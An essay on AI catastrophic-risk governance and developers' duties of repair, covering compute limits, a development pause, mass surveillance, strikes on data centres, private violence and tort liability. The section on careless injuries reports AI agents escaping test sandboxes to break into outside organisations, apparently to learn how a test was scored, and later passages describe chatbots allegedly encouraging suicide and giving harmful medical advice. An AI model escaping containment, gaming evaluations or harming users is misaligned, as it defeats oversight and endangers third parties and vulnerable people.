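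Proportionality gets harder to satisfy over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same degree of control, the threshold of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research instead.

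### Limits on publishing research

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid research that materially advances the world towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) or that makes violations harder to detect. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. This would restrict researchers' freedom of expression and everyone else's freedom to read their work, but it would concentrate the burden on a small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Restricting them may be better than monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

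Researchers do contribute to the risk, though each adds little. The more serious problem is that they may not be able to know what the law forbids. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a law that restricts expression must be clear enough for people to foresee its effects. In the draft treaty, a technical body can change which research is restricted, and in urgent cases its director-general can do so immediately for thirty days. A doctoral student could start a thesis lawfully and find it prohibited before she finished. Scher and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Such a serious charge would need a much firmer definition of what is forbidden.

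American nuclear secrecy is a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is restricted from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such restrictions violate free speech. Biologists at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California instead agreed on voluntary limits for dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Such limits raise no question of rights, but they bind only the people who agree to them.

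### A pause and the people waiting for cures

Consent is also the easiest way to justify slowing AI development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A company can consent to delaying its own work, but not on behalf of a patient who might have lived if a cure had come sooner.

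Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and they concede that it would forgo beneficial uses of AI. To limit the loss, they would let people continue using existing models, keep research on drug discovery and medical diagnosis legal, and allow officials to authorise larger training runs for medical technology. Patients would lose only the benefits that more capable general systems could have added, and nobody knows how large those are.

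About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a pause that delayed this benefit by ten years would result in 6 million more deaths. Counting expected deaths among people now alive, the pause is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would have prevented 10% of deaths, the threshold is 0.75 points. Someone who accepts the estimate of a 10% risk, which Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, could easily believe that a long pause would lower the risk by more than that.

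The sum leaves out how differently the pause affects people. A healthy 20-year-old runs a small risk of dying for lack of the cure and gains decades of protection. A patient with two years to live gains almost nothing and may die without the cure, although she did nothing to create the danger. Defenders of the pause can say that it merely fails to save her, since nobody has a right to a medicine that doesn't exist. But the government is stopping other people from developing the medicine, which is more like holding back a swimmer on the way to a drowning man.

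Governments already hold back rescuers of this kind. In *Hristozov v Bulgaria* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation when officials refused terminally ill cancer patients an experimental drug that no country had authorised. But Bulgaria's rules existed partly to protect patients from unsafe drugs, whereas a pause makes patients bear a risk for everyone else's sake. That is harder to justify to them, so the case for a pause depends on the medical exceptions and is weaker if the pause has no fixed review date.

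### Surveillance of everyone

The best-known argument for watching everybody comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. So far none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

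1. If technology keeps developing, it may reach a point where devastation becomes extremely likely by default. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation.
2. Some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, so threats of punishment would not stop all of them.
3. Secrecy, caution and controls on materials each work against some dangers but fail against others.
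4. A general ability to prevent devastation would therefore require extremely effective preventive policing, and strong global governance where the danger comes from states.

Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of the world's income.

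Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". A forum essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, disputes his premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. These objections question whether mass surveillance is necessary. The most important objection of this kind for AI is that, as long as building the most dangerous systems takes thousands of specialised chips, a government can watch data centres and leave homes alone. Bostrom thinks it unclear that domestic surveillance would help where states are racing each other.

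His argument would be much stronger if a lone person could train a dangerous system at home, or use an existing one to make a pandemic virus. Even then, narrower measures might be enough for a particular threat. For biological weapons, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so nobody would need their own machine to make it.

Liability is a more serious obstacle when surveillance leads to punishment. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction if it were easy. At one in a million, the system would watch 8 billion people to find 8,000. He also mentions locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city, and expects that after a few such attacks the public would accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is a prediction about public opinion,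 and public acceptance wouldn't make the hundred liable. European law is more tolerant of surveillance itself. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required safeguards, including independent authorisation, that Britain's system lacked.

### State force against a data centre

All these measures need some way to deal with people who refuse to comply. In a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He defends that statement in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), explaining that he means a conventional strike by states on a facility violating an established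 ban, after diplomacy has failed. He says that threatening such a strike plainly in advance is the best way to avoid ever carrying it out. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is less explicit, starting with diplomacy and sanctions but letting states escalate to other means of disrupting a project.

Such a strike could be necessary if a hidden project were close to success. At declared sites, the remote switches planned under the treaty would be a milder option if they worked. Some of the engineers inside may be liable, but the guards and cleaners are not, so warning people in time to leave would make a large moral difference.

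Whether the strike is proportionate depends on the risk of escalation. Yudkowsky thinks North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, would probably not retaliate because it would expect to suffer for doing so. Suppose he is nearly right, and the strike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. That is a million expected deaths. On a simple count of lives, the strike is still worthwhile if the data centre adds more than 0.0125 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A government could therefore use the count to justify risking nuclear war on a faint suspicion, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

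Lawful authority is the hardest test. The United Nations Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's approval. A commenter on a forum copy of Yudkowsky's article objects that no treaty he knows of permits force against a country that hasn't signed it, unless that country attacks first. He argues that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is not a precedent because it was unlawful, although he thinks Israel was right to carry it out. Yudkowsky accepts that most treaties bind only their signatories. The Security Council could authorise force if its permanent members supported the ban, and the treaty would need American and Chinese support anyway. Without the Council's approval, each state would decide for itself which data centres were dangerous enough to destroy.

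States have already begun to attack data centres for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain (Moffet and Travers 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) describes the strikes as the first documented deliberate military attacks on commercial data centres. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that a commercial data centre may sometimes be a lawful military target if it supports military AI. This would not cover a centre that only trained a powerful civilian model, because the laws of war require a target to contribute effectively to military action.

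### Why none of this licenses private violence

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary device. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who faces a charge of attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Duffy (2026) found several social media users who called the attack "justified". They might argue that if defending billions of lives can justify an airstrike, it can justify an attack on a person who builds AI. But a theory of defensive force permits harm only when the harm meets all of the theory's tests. The scale of extinction distorts some of those tests, and private violence fails all the others.

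Violence against AI companies would not prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky points out that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the company, its owners would replace him, and that if one company collapsed, others would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would not prevent 5% of the deaths in an extinction. He adds that the public and politicians turn against movements that use violence.

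His argument about effects should persuade people who share his fears, but it isn't enough, because someone could always convince himself that his own attack would be the exception. Violence would be unnecessary even if it did slow a company down, because laws on AI are changing quickly, treaties are under discussion, and people can vote, sue, protest and strike. The danger is also not an attack in progress that only immediate force could stop.

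An AI researcher or executive is not liable to be killed or injured for contributing to a possible catastrophe. The catastrophe also depends on thousands of other people's choices, and he may sincerely believe that his work makes it less likely. Whatever responsibility he has for the risk may make him liable to regulation, fines or the loss of his business, which are enough to stop him if the law requires it. An incendiary device thrown at his house would also endanger his family and neighbours, who have no responsibility for AI.

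Private attackers also lack authority. Yudkowsky says that lawful force should be predictable and avoidable and come from a short list of known sources, so that people can escape it by obeying the rules. If private conviction were enough, anyone with a high estimate of some risk could attack whomever he blamed for it, and no one would know how to be safe. One commenter on his essay rejects the link between legitimate force and the state. He cites the English Parliament's war against Charles I, which he thinks was legitimate because Parliament upheld norms that the king had broken. The example shows that governments can lose their authority, but not that a lone attacker who answers to nobody has any. Even if the commenter were right about states, the objections from effect, necessity and liability would remain.

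Leading safety campaigners condemned the attack at once. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years but had no role in the organisation and had attended none of its events.

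### Can rights veto everything?

People who fear catastrophe worry instead that rights will block every measure that might work. Licensing restricts property and trade, monitoring intrudes on privacy, and publication limits restrict speech. If each of these rights were an absolute constraint, a government could do almost nothing, and the companies creating the risk would benefit most. But the people at risk also have a right to life. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), legitimate aims such as medical research or national defence could never justify developing AI if the unintended result were human extinction. That seems right if extinction would result, but a state regulating today knows only that there is some chance of it.

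Property, privacy and expression are qualified rights, so a government can license developers and inspect data centres without claiming an exception to morality. None of the measures short of force requires torture or forced labour. The government must still satisfy a court that each measure is necessary and proportionate.

This reply could make preventing extinction seem a good enough reason for anything. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their system, and propose narrow powers, transparency and shared control by several countries. They also argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument for some public control, but it doesn't show that each proposed power is necessary.

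Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights during an actual or imminent emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. An estimate that AI might cause extinction within a century would probably not count as an imminent emergency, but good evidence that a particular data centre was about to finish training an uncontrollable system might.

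## Developers' duties to repair harms they have caused

A company that has injured people has a duty to make up for the injury. That duty did not arise in the budget case, because a public fund was paying and nothing suggested that the fund had harmed anyone. Suppose instead that the payer is the AI developer whose system injured the 3,000, lowering each of them from 49 to 25. Remedy would then restore exactly what they lost. The developer can afford only one programme, and Safeguard still has the higher expected value.

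### Corrective justice and the duties it resembles

Corrective justice requires a wrongdoer to repair the loss she has wrongfully caused. Gardner (2011), in *What is Tort Law For?*, explains how Aristotle contrasted it with distributive justice. Distributive justice is like division, because it shares out goods among several people who might hold them. Corrective justice is like addition and subtraction, because it concerns two people at a time and whether to return what one has lost to the other. Punishment and aid differ from both.

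| Duty | Who must act | Why | What it would mean for the 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective justice | The developer | It wrongfully caused their loss | 24 units each |
| Distributive justice | Whoever shares out resources, usually the state | They have less than a fair share | Enough to reach a fair share, whoever injured them |
| Punishment | The state | The developer did wrong | Perhaps nothing, since a fine goes to the treasury |
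| Aid | Anyone able to help | They are in need | Help, if nobody else needs it more |

Injured people sue under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib thinks tort law exists to do corrective justice between the two parties, not to serve outside aims such as preventing accidents. Richard Posner objects that this doesn't explain why wrongdoers should pay. His own reason is that requiring them to pay makes society richer. On that view, the developer's duty to pay the 3,000 would depend on the economic effects, so a large enough benefit elsewhere could cancel it.

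Gardner offers a different reason, which he calls the continuity thesis. He borrows Neil MacCormick's example of a father who promises to take his children to the beach but has to spend the day helping a student in serious trouble. The father can no longer keep the promise, but he should take the children tomorrow if he can. Part of the reason for the promise was to avoid disappointing them, and that reason still applies. Going tomorrow is the closest he can now come to satisfying it.

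Similarly, the developer had a duty not to ruin the lives of the 3,000 because of what they stood to lose. Once it has injured them, the same reasons require it to do the next best thing and restore what they lost. This is why repair must go to them and not to other people who would gain more. Gardner adds that repair always leaves something undone, and that regret is the fitting response to what remains. This is clearest when someone dies, because paying the family gives nothing back to the dead person.

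### Ross on reparation and beneficence

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, treats reparation and beneficence as separate duties. A person has a duty of reparation because of her own past wrongful act, and a duty of beneficence because she could make somebody's life better. Ross calls both prima facie duties, meaning that each counts towards what she ought to do but can give way to a weightier one. He objects that theories with a single duty to produce good treat other people only as possible beneficiaries, when some are also creditors. He thinks we should generally pay our debts before giving to charity.

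The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes Ross's example, in which keeping a promise would do 100 units of good for Edward and breaking it would do 101 for James. Ross thinks the promise still binds unless the gap is much larger. He generally gives reparation the same priority over the general good. Safeguard's lead of about 11% is larger than the gap in his example, but probably not large enough to outweigh a duty of reparation.

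Ross gives no rule for how much good is enough to override a special duty. David Phillips reads these duties as intensifiers, which strengthen the reason to benefit a particular person. If the developer's debt makes each unit for the 3,000 count for more than 1.11 units for a stranger, Remedy ranks first. If 10¹⁴ future lives also depend on Safeguard, the multiplier would have to be nearly 14,000. Ross lets benevolence override a promise only when the good at stake is very great and the promise is comparatively trivial. A ruined livelihood isn't trivial, although it might seem so beside a billion units. Ross therefore gives good support to Remedy in the basic case and much less when future generations count.

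### The argument that repair comes first

The case for Remedy has four premises.

1. The developer wronged the 3,000 by injuring them.
2. Its conduct caused their loss.
3. Whoever wrongfully causes a loss owes repair to the person who suffered it.
4. A debtor may not spend on other people what she needs to pay her creditors.

It follows that the developer must pay for Remedy first, even though Safeguard has the higher expected value.

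Under the third premise, the developer cannot count Safeguard as repair. Safeguard does protect the 3,000, but each of them is now at 25 units and faces only a one-in-ten-million risk of losing them. Safeguard is therefore worth 0.0075 units to them in total, while the developer owes them 72,000.

Insolvency law supports the fourth premise, since courts can often recover gifts that a debtor made when she couldn't pay what she owed. But Ross's exception applies here too. If a debtor could stop a disaster with the money she has, few people would tell her to pay her creditors first. So the premise holds for ordinary amounts of good but becomes doubtful for enormous ones.

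The argument doesn't apply to a public fund that injured nobody. But Gardner thinks the state can act on a wrongdoer's behalf when it takes her money and passes it to the victim. The fund could therefore collect the cost of Remedy from the developer and spend its own money on Safeguard. Whenever the developer can afford to pay, corrective justice removes the conflict in the budget case.

### Injuries that nobody caused carelessly

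Harming someone doesn't by itself create a duty to repair the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* gives the example of an opponent who hurts your pride by beating you at tennis. You can't sue her, because she had no duty to let you win. If the 3,000 lost their jobs only because customers preferred a cheaper AI service, the first premise is false. They may still have a claim to help from the state, but it would be based on distributive justice.

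A developer that injures people despite taking reasonable care is harder to judge. The agent intrusions of 2026 raise this problem because the developers' systems caused the damage with no user involved. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI investigated and concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

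Eight American states have sued OpenAI over harm to children. *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (RadarOnline, 2026) quotes a filing in which the Kansas attorney general also cites AI agents that hacked into other companies.

The companies' disclosures establish who caused the intrusions, but not whether anyone was careless. A configuration error probably counts as carelessness, but if an agent escaped from a test environment that met every known standard, a court applying an ordinary negligence rule might award the victim nothing.

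On Gardner's account, the victim might still have a claim. He distinguishes acts that are wrong whatever the agent does afterwards from acts that are wrong only if she fails to correct them. Running a dangerous test might belong to the second group, in which case a company may run one if it pays for any harm that results. The law already applies this kind of rule, called strict liability, to people who use explosives or keep wild animals. Under such a rule the developer's wrong would be its failure to pay, and the argument for repair would still hold. The rule also seems fair, because the company chose to run the test and expected to gain from it, while the organisation it broke into did neither.

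Some intrusions wrong people without harming them much. Suppose an AI agent copied 3,000 patients' files from a public health insurer's website, but nobody else ever saw them. The developer should tell the patients, delete the copies and pay to secure the site. It wouldn't owe each patient 24 units, because none of them lost that much.

### Injuries that pass through users

Chatbot developers are more likely to dispute the second premise, that they caused the harm. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several suits against OpenAI. In 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" of the product. Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself, and that it helped the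 gunman who killed two people at Florida State University.

Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs against technology companies, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October. One is for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that the company alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability among the claims as well as negligence. Under California product liability law, a seller can have to pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness.

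OpenAI's defence in the Raine case assumes that a company isn't responsible for harm that results from a user's own choice. A person's choice often reduces other people's responsibility for the result, but much less when they should have guarded against that choice. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning child can't excuse herself by saying that the child swam out too far. A company that offers a chatbot to teenagers should expect some of them to be suicidal, so if the allegations are true, "misuse" is a weak defence. It is a stronger defence in the Florida case, where most of the responsibility lies with the gunman.

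The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine and discouraged her from telling her doctors, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). She wasn't trying to harm herself, so her choice breaks the chain of causation only if she should have known better than to trust the advice. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older version and that newer models handle such situations better. It withdrew the older model the day after she died. Improving later models may protect other users, but it doesn't repair the harm to her parents.

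The clearest example of a payment involves another chatbot company, Character.AI. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle suits by several families, including that of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. The parties didn't disclose the terms, and a settlement doesn't establish who was at fault.

Responsibility can also be shared. Robert Williams's $300,000 settlement for his wrongful arrest came from Detroit, which had used the face-recognition software, not from the company that supplied it. Gardner mentions that a court may divide a loss 60:40 when the injured person was partly to blame. If the developer were responsible for 60% of what the 3,000 lost, it would owe them 43,200 units. Another company that deployed the system might owe the other 28,800. If nobody owed the remainder, that part of Remedy would be aid, and it would have to be weighed against Safeguard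 without the priority Ross gives to debts.

### Victims nobody can trace

Sometimes a developer knows how many people it injured but not which ones. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejected 3,000 of 30,000 applicants, costing each of them 24 units, and statistical evidence proves the number without identifying the victims. The developer could pay every applicant a tenth of that loss, or 2.4 units, for a total of 72,000. This is the full amount it owes, but 90% of the money would go to people it never injured, and each victim would receive a tenth of what she is owed.

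The plan still seems better than letting the developer keep the money, since a debt remains even when the creditor is hard to find. It is also better than spending the money on Safeguard. American courts sometimes give unclaimed settlement money to organisations that help people like the victims, on the ground that this comes closest to paying the victims themselves. By that reasoning, the developer should pay for something like help for people whom hiring software has shut out of work. But the fewer victims the developer can trace, the more this spending resembles aid, and the weaker the case for putting it before Safeguard.

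### The developer's duty to make its own product safe

The main reply on Safeguard's behalf is that if the developer's own product might cause the catastrophe, Safeguard is a way of not killing people. That is also a special duty, so the developer's position differs from that of a charity choosing between good causes. Ross thinks the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to do good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he would also rank it above reparation. For example, it would be wrong to injure a stranger to pay a debt.

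The strength of the reply depends on how much of the risk comes from the developer's product. Let *k* be the factor by which any special duty multiplies the weight of a benefit, and *s* the share of the risk that the developer creates. Then Remedy scores 72,000 × *k*, and Safeguard scores 80,000 × (*sk* + 1 − *s*).

| Weight of a special duty (*k*) | Share of the risk the developer must create for Safeguard to rank first |
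|---|---|
| 1.5 | More than 70% |
| 2 | More than 80% |
| 10 | More than 89% |

A developer that creates a third of the risk therefore can't use this reply unless the duty not to harm weighs considerably more than the duty to repair. If the duty to repair doubled the weight of a benefit and the duty not to harm quadrupled it, creating half the risk would be more than enough for a developer to use the reply.

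The reply has a weakness whatever the weights, because a company can usually meet its duty not to harm people by stopping the dangerous activity, which doesn't use up the money for its victims. A driver who has hit a pedestrian can't refuse to pay compensation because he needs the money for new brakes, since he could stop driving. Stopping would cost the developer revenue, but its own profit is a poor reason to leave the 3,000 unpaid. If the developer answers that rivals would build the same system anyway, it is claiming to make the world safer than it would otherwise be, which is again an appeal to beneficence rather than to the duty not to harm.

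The reply is strongest when stopping would no longer help. A company that has published a model for anyone to download can't recall it. If that model could cause a catastrophe and only the company knew how to prevent it, the company's duty to prevent it would be at least as strong as its duty to the 3,000.

Repair and safety also overlap. Mathias Habib's parents want damages, and want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe. Spending on these measures would meet part of their demand and protect other children, but it wouldn't compensate the family.

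### Liability for a catastrophe nobody could pay for

After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay damages, receive them or judge the case. Repair would fail well before that point. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At the $7 million a life that Shulman and Thornley use, the damages would be $7 trillion, which would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any insurance policy. The developer would then have no financial reason to care whether the death toll might be even higher. Its moral duty would be unaffected, and on Gardner's account an injury beyond repair leaves the most of that duty unfulfilled. But a company that responds mainly to the damages it expects to pay will take too little care to prevent the worst outcomes.

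In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers in advance for uninsurable catastrophes. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes his framework as combining strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The framework also includes punitive damages, which a court would add to compensation after a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, if the accident came from the same kind of danger as an uninsurable catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

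In the simplest form of the calculation, *H* is the expected harm from uninsurable outcomes and *q* is the chance of a smaller accident that exposes the same danger. If the court awards *H*/*q* after such an accident, the developer's expected payment is *q* × *H*/*q* = *H*. Safeguard's catastrophe involves 800 expected deaths, so at $7 million each, *H* is $5.6 billion.

| Chance of a smaller accident (*q*) | Punitive damages needed |
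|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $11.2 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $112 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5.6 trillion |

The last row shows the proposal's main limit. If a catastrophe would probably come without warning, the necessary award would be more than any company could pay, and the original problem returns. Weil concedes in a post for LawAI, a research institute, that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when smaller accidents are unlikely. He also thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to hold a leading company liable when its progress leads rivals to take less care.

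Developers might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If a company cut the chance of a small accident from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40 by fixing only the symptoms, its expected bill would fall from $5.6 billion to $2.8 billion, but a catastrophe would be just as likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a company pays most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but nobody yet has the evidence about this correlation that courts would need.

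American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, although it may consider the danger to others in judging how bad the conduct was. The Court has also indicated that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If an accident did $100 million of damage, this ratio would limit the award to about $900 million, far short of $112 billion.

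In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with three authors who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators act. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers don't bear the full cost of the risks they create. He seems right about incentives, but his proposal's limits suggest that regulators would still have to deal with dangers that come without warning.

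Weil's punitive damages aren't corrective justice in Weinrib's sense, because they charge the developer for deaths that haven't happened and would usually go to someone who lost far less. They apply the expected-value method in court, and they could harm real victims. If a first award of $112 billion bankrupted the developer, people it injured later would receive nothing. Anyone who accepts the argument for repair should therefore want courts to make sure everyone injured is compensated first, and to collect punitive damages only from what remains.

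## Claims against those who profit from data extraction and underpaid labour

Only the wrongdoer has a duty of repair, but the wrongdoer may be bankrupt or impossible to find while other people keep what the wrong produced. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, someone who gains from a wrong owes something to its victims even if she neither committed it nor chose to gain from it. Suppose a data supplier took the records of the 3,000 and underpaid them for labelling, which left each of them at 25 instead of 49, and then went out of business. An AI company bought the resulting dataset in good faith and profits from it. The company has injured nobody, but under this principle it owes the 3,000 something, so it isn't in quite the same position as a charity choosing between good causes.

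### Butt's argument

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt imagines four farmers on an island. Three of them, A, B and C, each grow 200 kilos of a root crop a year, the least a person can live on, and the fourth works from dawn to dusk to grow 700. A secretly tries to divert the underground river to her own land, but the water goes to B instead. B harvests 400 kilos, while A's and C's crops fail. A then dies, and C will die too unless someone gives her 200 kilos. The fourth farmer has the most to spare, but Butt thinks B should provide the food, because B's extra 200 kilos came from the same act that ruined C's crop.

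He extends the principle to victims who are not destitute.

1. Anyone who condemns an act as unjust because of the harm it does must also want that harm undone.
2. Someone who refuses to help undo the harm because it has benefited her undermines her own condemnation.
3. If the wrongdoer can't or won't compensate the victim, the duty therefore falls on those who have gained.
4. Nobody has to pay so much that she ends up worse off than if the wrong had not happened.

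Butt limits payment in response to the philosopher Robert Fullinwider. In Fullinwider's example, your neighbour pays a construction crew to repave his driveway, and his enemy tricks the crew into paving yours. Fullinwider thinks it would be generous to reimburse your neighbour but that you have no duty to. Butt agrees that you needn't pay the full £500, which you might never have wanted to spend. But if you would gladly have paid £200 for the work, you can give your neighbour £200 without ending up worse off.

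Lindstad (2019), in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, objects that the first two steps apply to everyone. If serious condemnation requires helping to undo the harm, it requires this of anyone who can afford to help, whether or not they gained from the wrong. The objection seems right. A beneficiary can pay without ending up worse off than if the wrong had never happened, which is some reason to ask her first, but anyone who has had a stroke of luck can likewise pay without ending up worse off than they would have been without it.

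### When a gain creates a debt

The principle also needs a limit, since almost every event benefits somebody. Barry and Wiens's *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* describes a man who retreats to a café to avoid a terrorist's bomb and meets a woman there. They go into business together and become rich. They have profited from the bomb, but it seems far-fetched that they owe its victims a special debt. By contrast, if Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan and disappears, Susan has to return it.

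Their explanation is that Susan keeps John's claim unresolved by keeping the car. On their view, an innocent beneficiary has a duty to the victim only if keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. The beneficiary may have something, or its value, to which the victim has a claim. Or the beneficiary may have gained through a practice that violates the victim's claims, as men do if their law firm makes it harder for women to win promotion. The duty ends once the victim has full compensation, so Susan owes John nothing if Bill pays him for the car.

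Lindstad replies that anyone who could compensate John but doesn't leaves his claim unresolved too. The reply is weak in the case of the car, because John can demand it back only from Susan. It is stronger for gains that the victims never owned, such as a promotion or a better AI model.

Haydar and Øverland (2014) argue in *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* that there is a strong duty to give up innocent gains only if further factors are present. Lindstad credits them with showing that our intuitions clearly differ depending on whether the wrongdoer intended the benefit. Barry and Wiens doubt that intention matters in itself. In 1993 a man stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles so that Steffi Graf could regain the top ranking, and they don't think Graf owed Seles a different kind of duty from the other players who gained from her absence. Intention is hard to apply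 to the data supplier anyway, because the supplier wanted its customer to benefit only because the customer would pay.

Robert Huseby's *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) rejects the principle that beneficiaries should pay. On his view, an innocent gain creates no special debt, and the fact that one act produced both a gain and a loss is a "quite superficial reason" to favour the person who lost. Duus-Otterström tests this view with a theft in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (2017). Ada steals $100 from Bob and gives it to Clare, who knows nothing about the theft. Somebody else robs David of $100. Critics like Huseby say that if Clare should give up the money, she might as well toss a coin between Bob and David. Duus-Otterström answers that if Ada gave Clare the money because Bob dislikes Clare, returning it to Bob defeats Ada's plan. But that answer covers only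 wrongs done with this kind of aim, and a company that underpays its workers usually has no wish to spite them.

Barry and Kirby give a more general reply in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*. If the men in the law firm had a duty to give up their gains only because good luck should be shared, they could fulfil it by helping anyone who has had bad luck, but they seem to owe something to the women in the firm. This reply is persuasive where beneficiaries and victims belong to one institution, but it less clearly applies to an AI company and people it has never dealt with. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) argues that the beneficiary pays principle can be defended only as a matter of distributive justice.

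### The full loss, the gain or a share

The 3,000 people have lost 72,000 units in total. Suppose the AI company gained a third of the cost of Remedy from the wrong, which is enough to restore 24,000 units. There are four possible answers to how much the company owes.

| What the company owes | Units | For each of the 3,000 | Weight the debt needs for Remedy to rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full loss | 72,000 | 24 | 1.11 |
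| Its whole gain | 24,000 | 8 | 1.33 |
| A share, if others gained too | 18,000 | 6 | 1.44 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | No weight is enough |

The last column assumes that the company can fund only one programme. It shows how many units of aid each unit owed must be worth for Remedy to rank above Safeguard.

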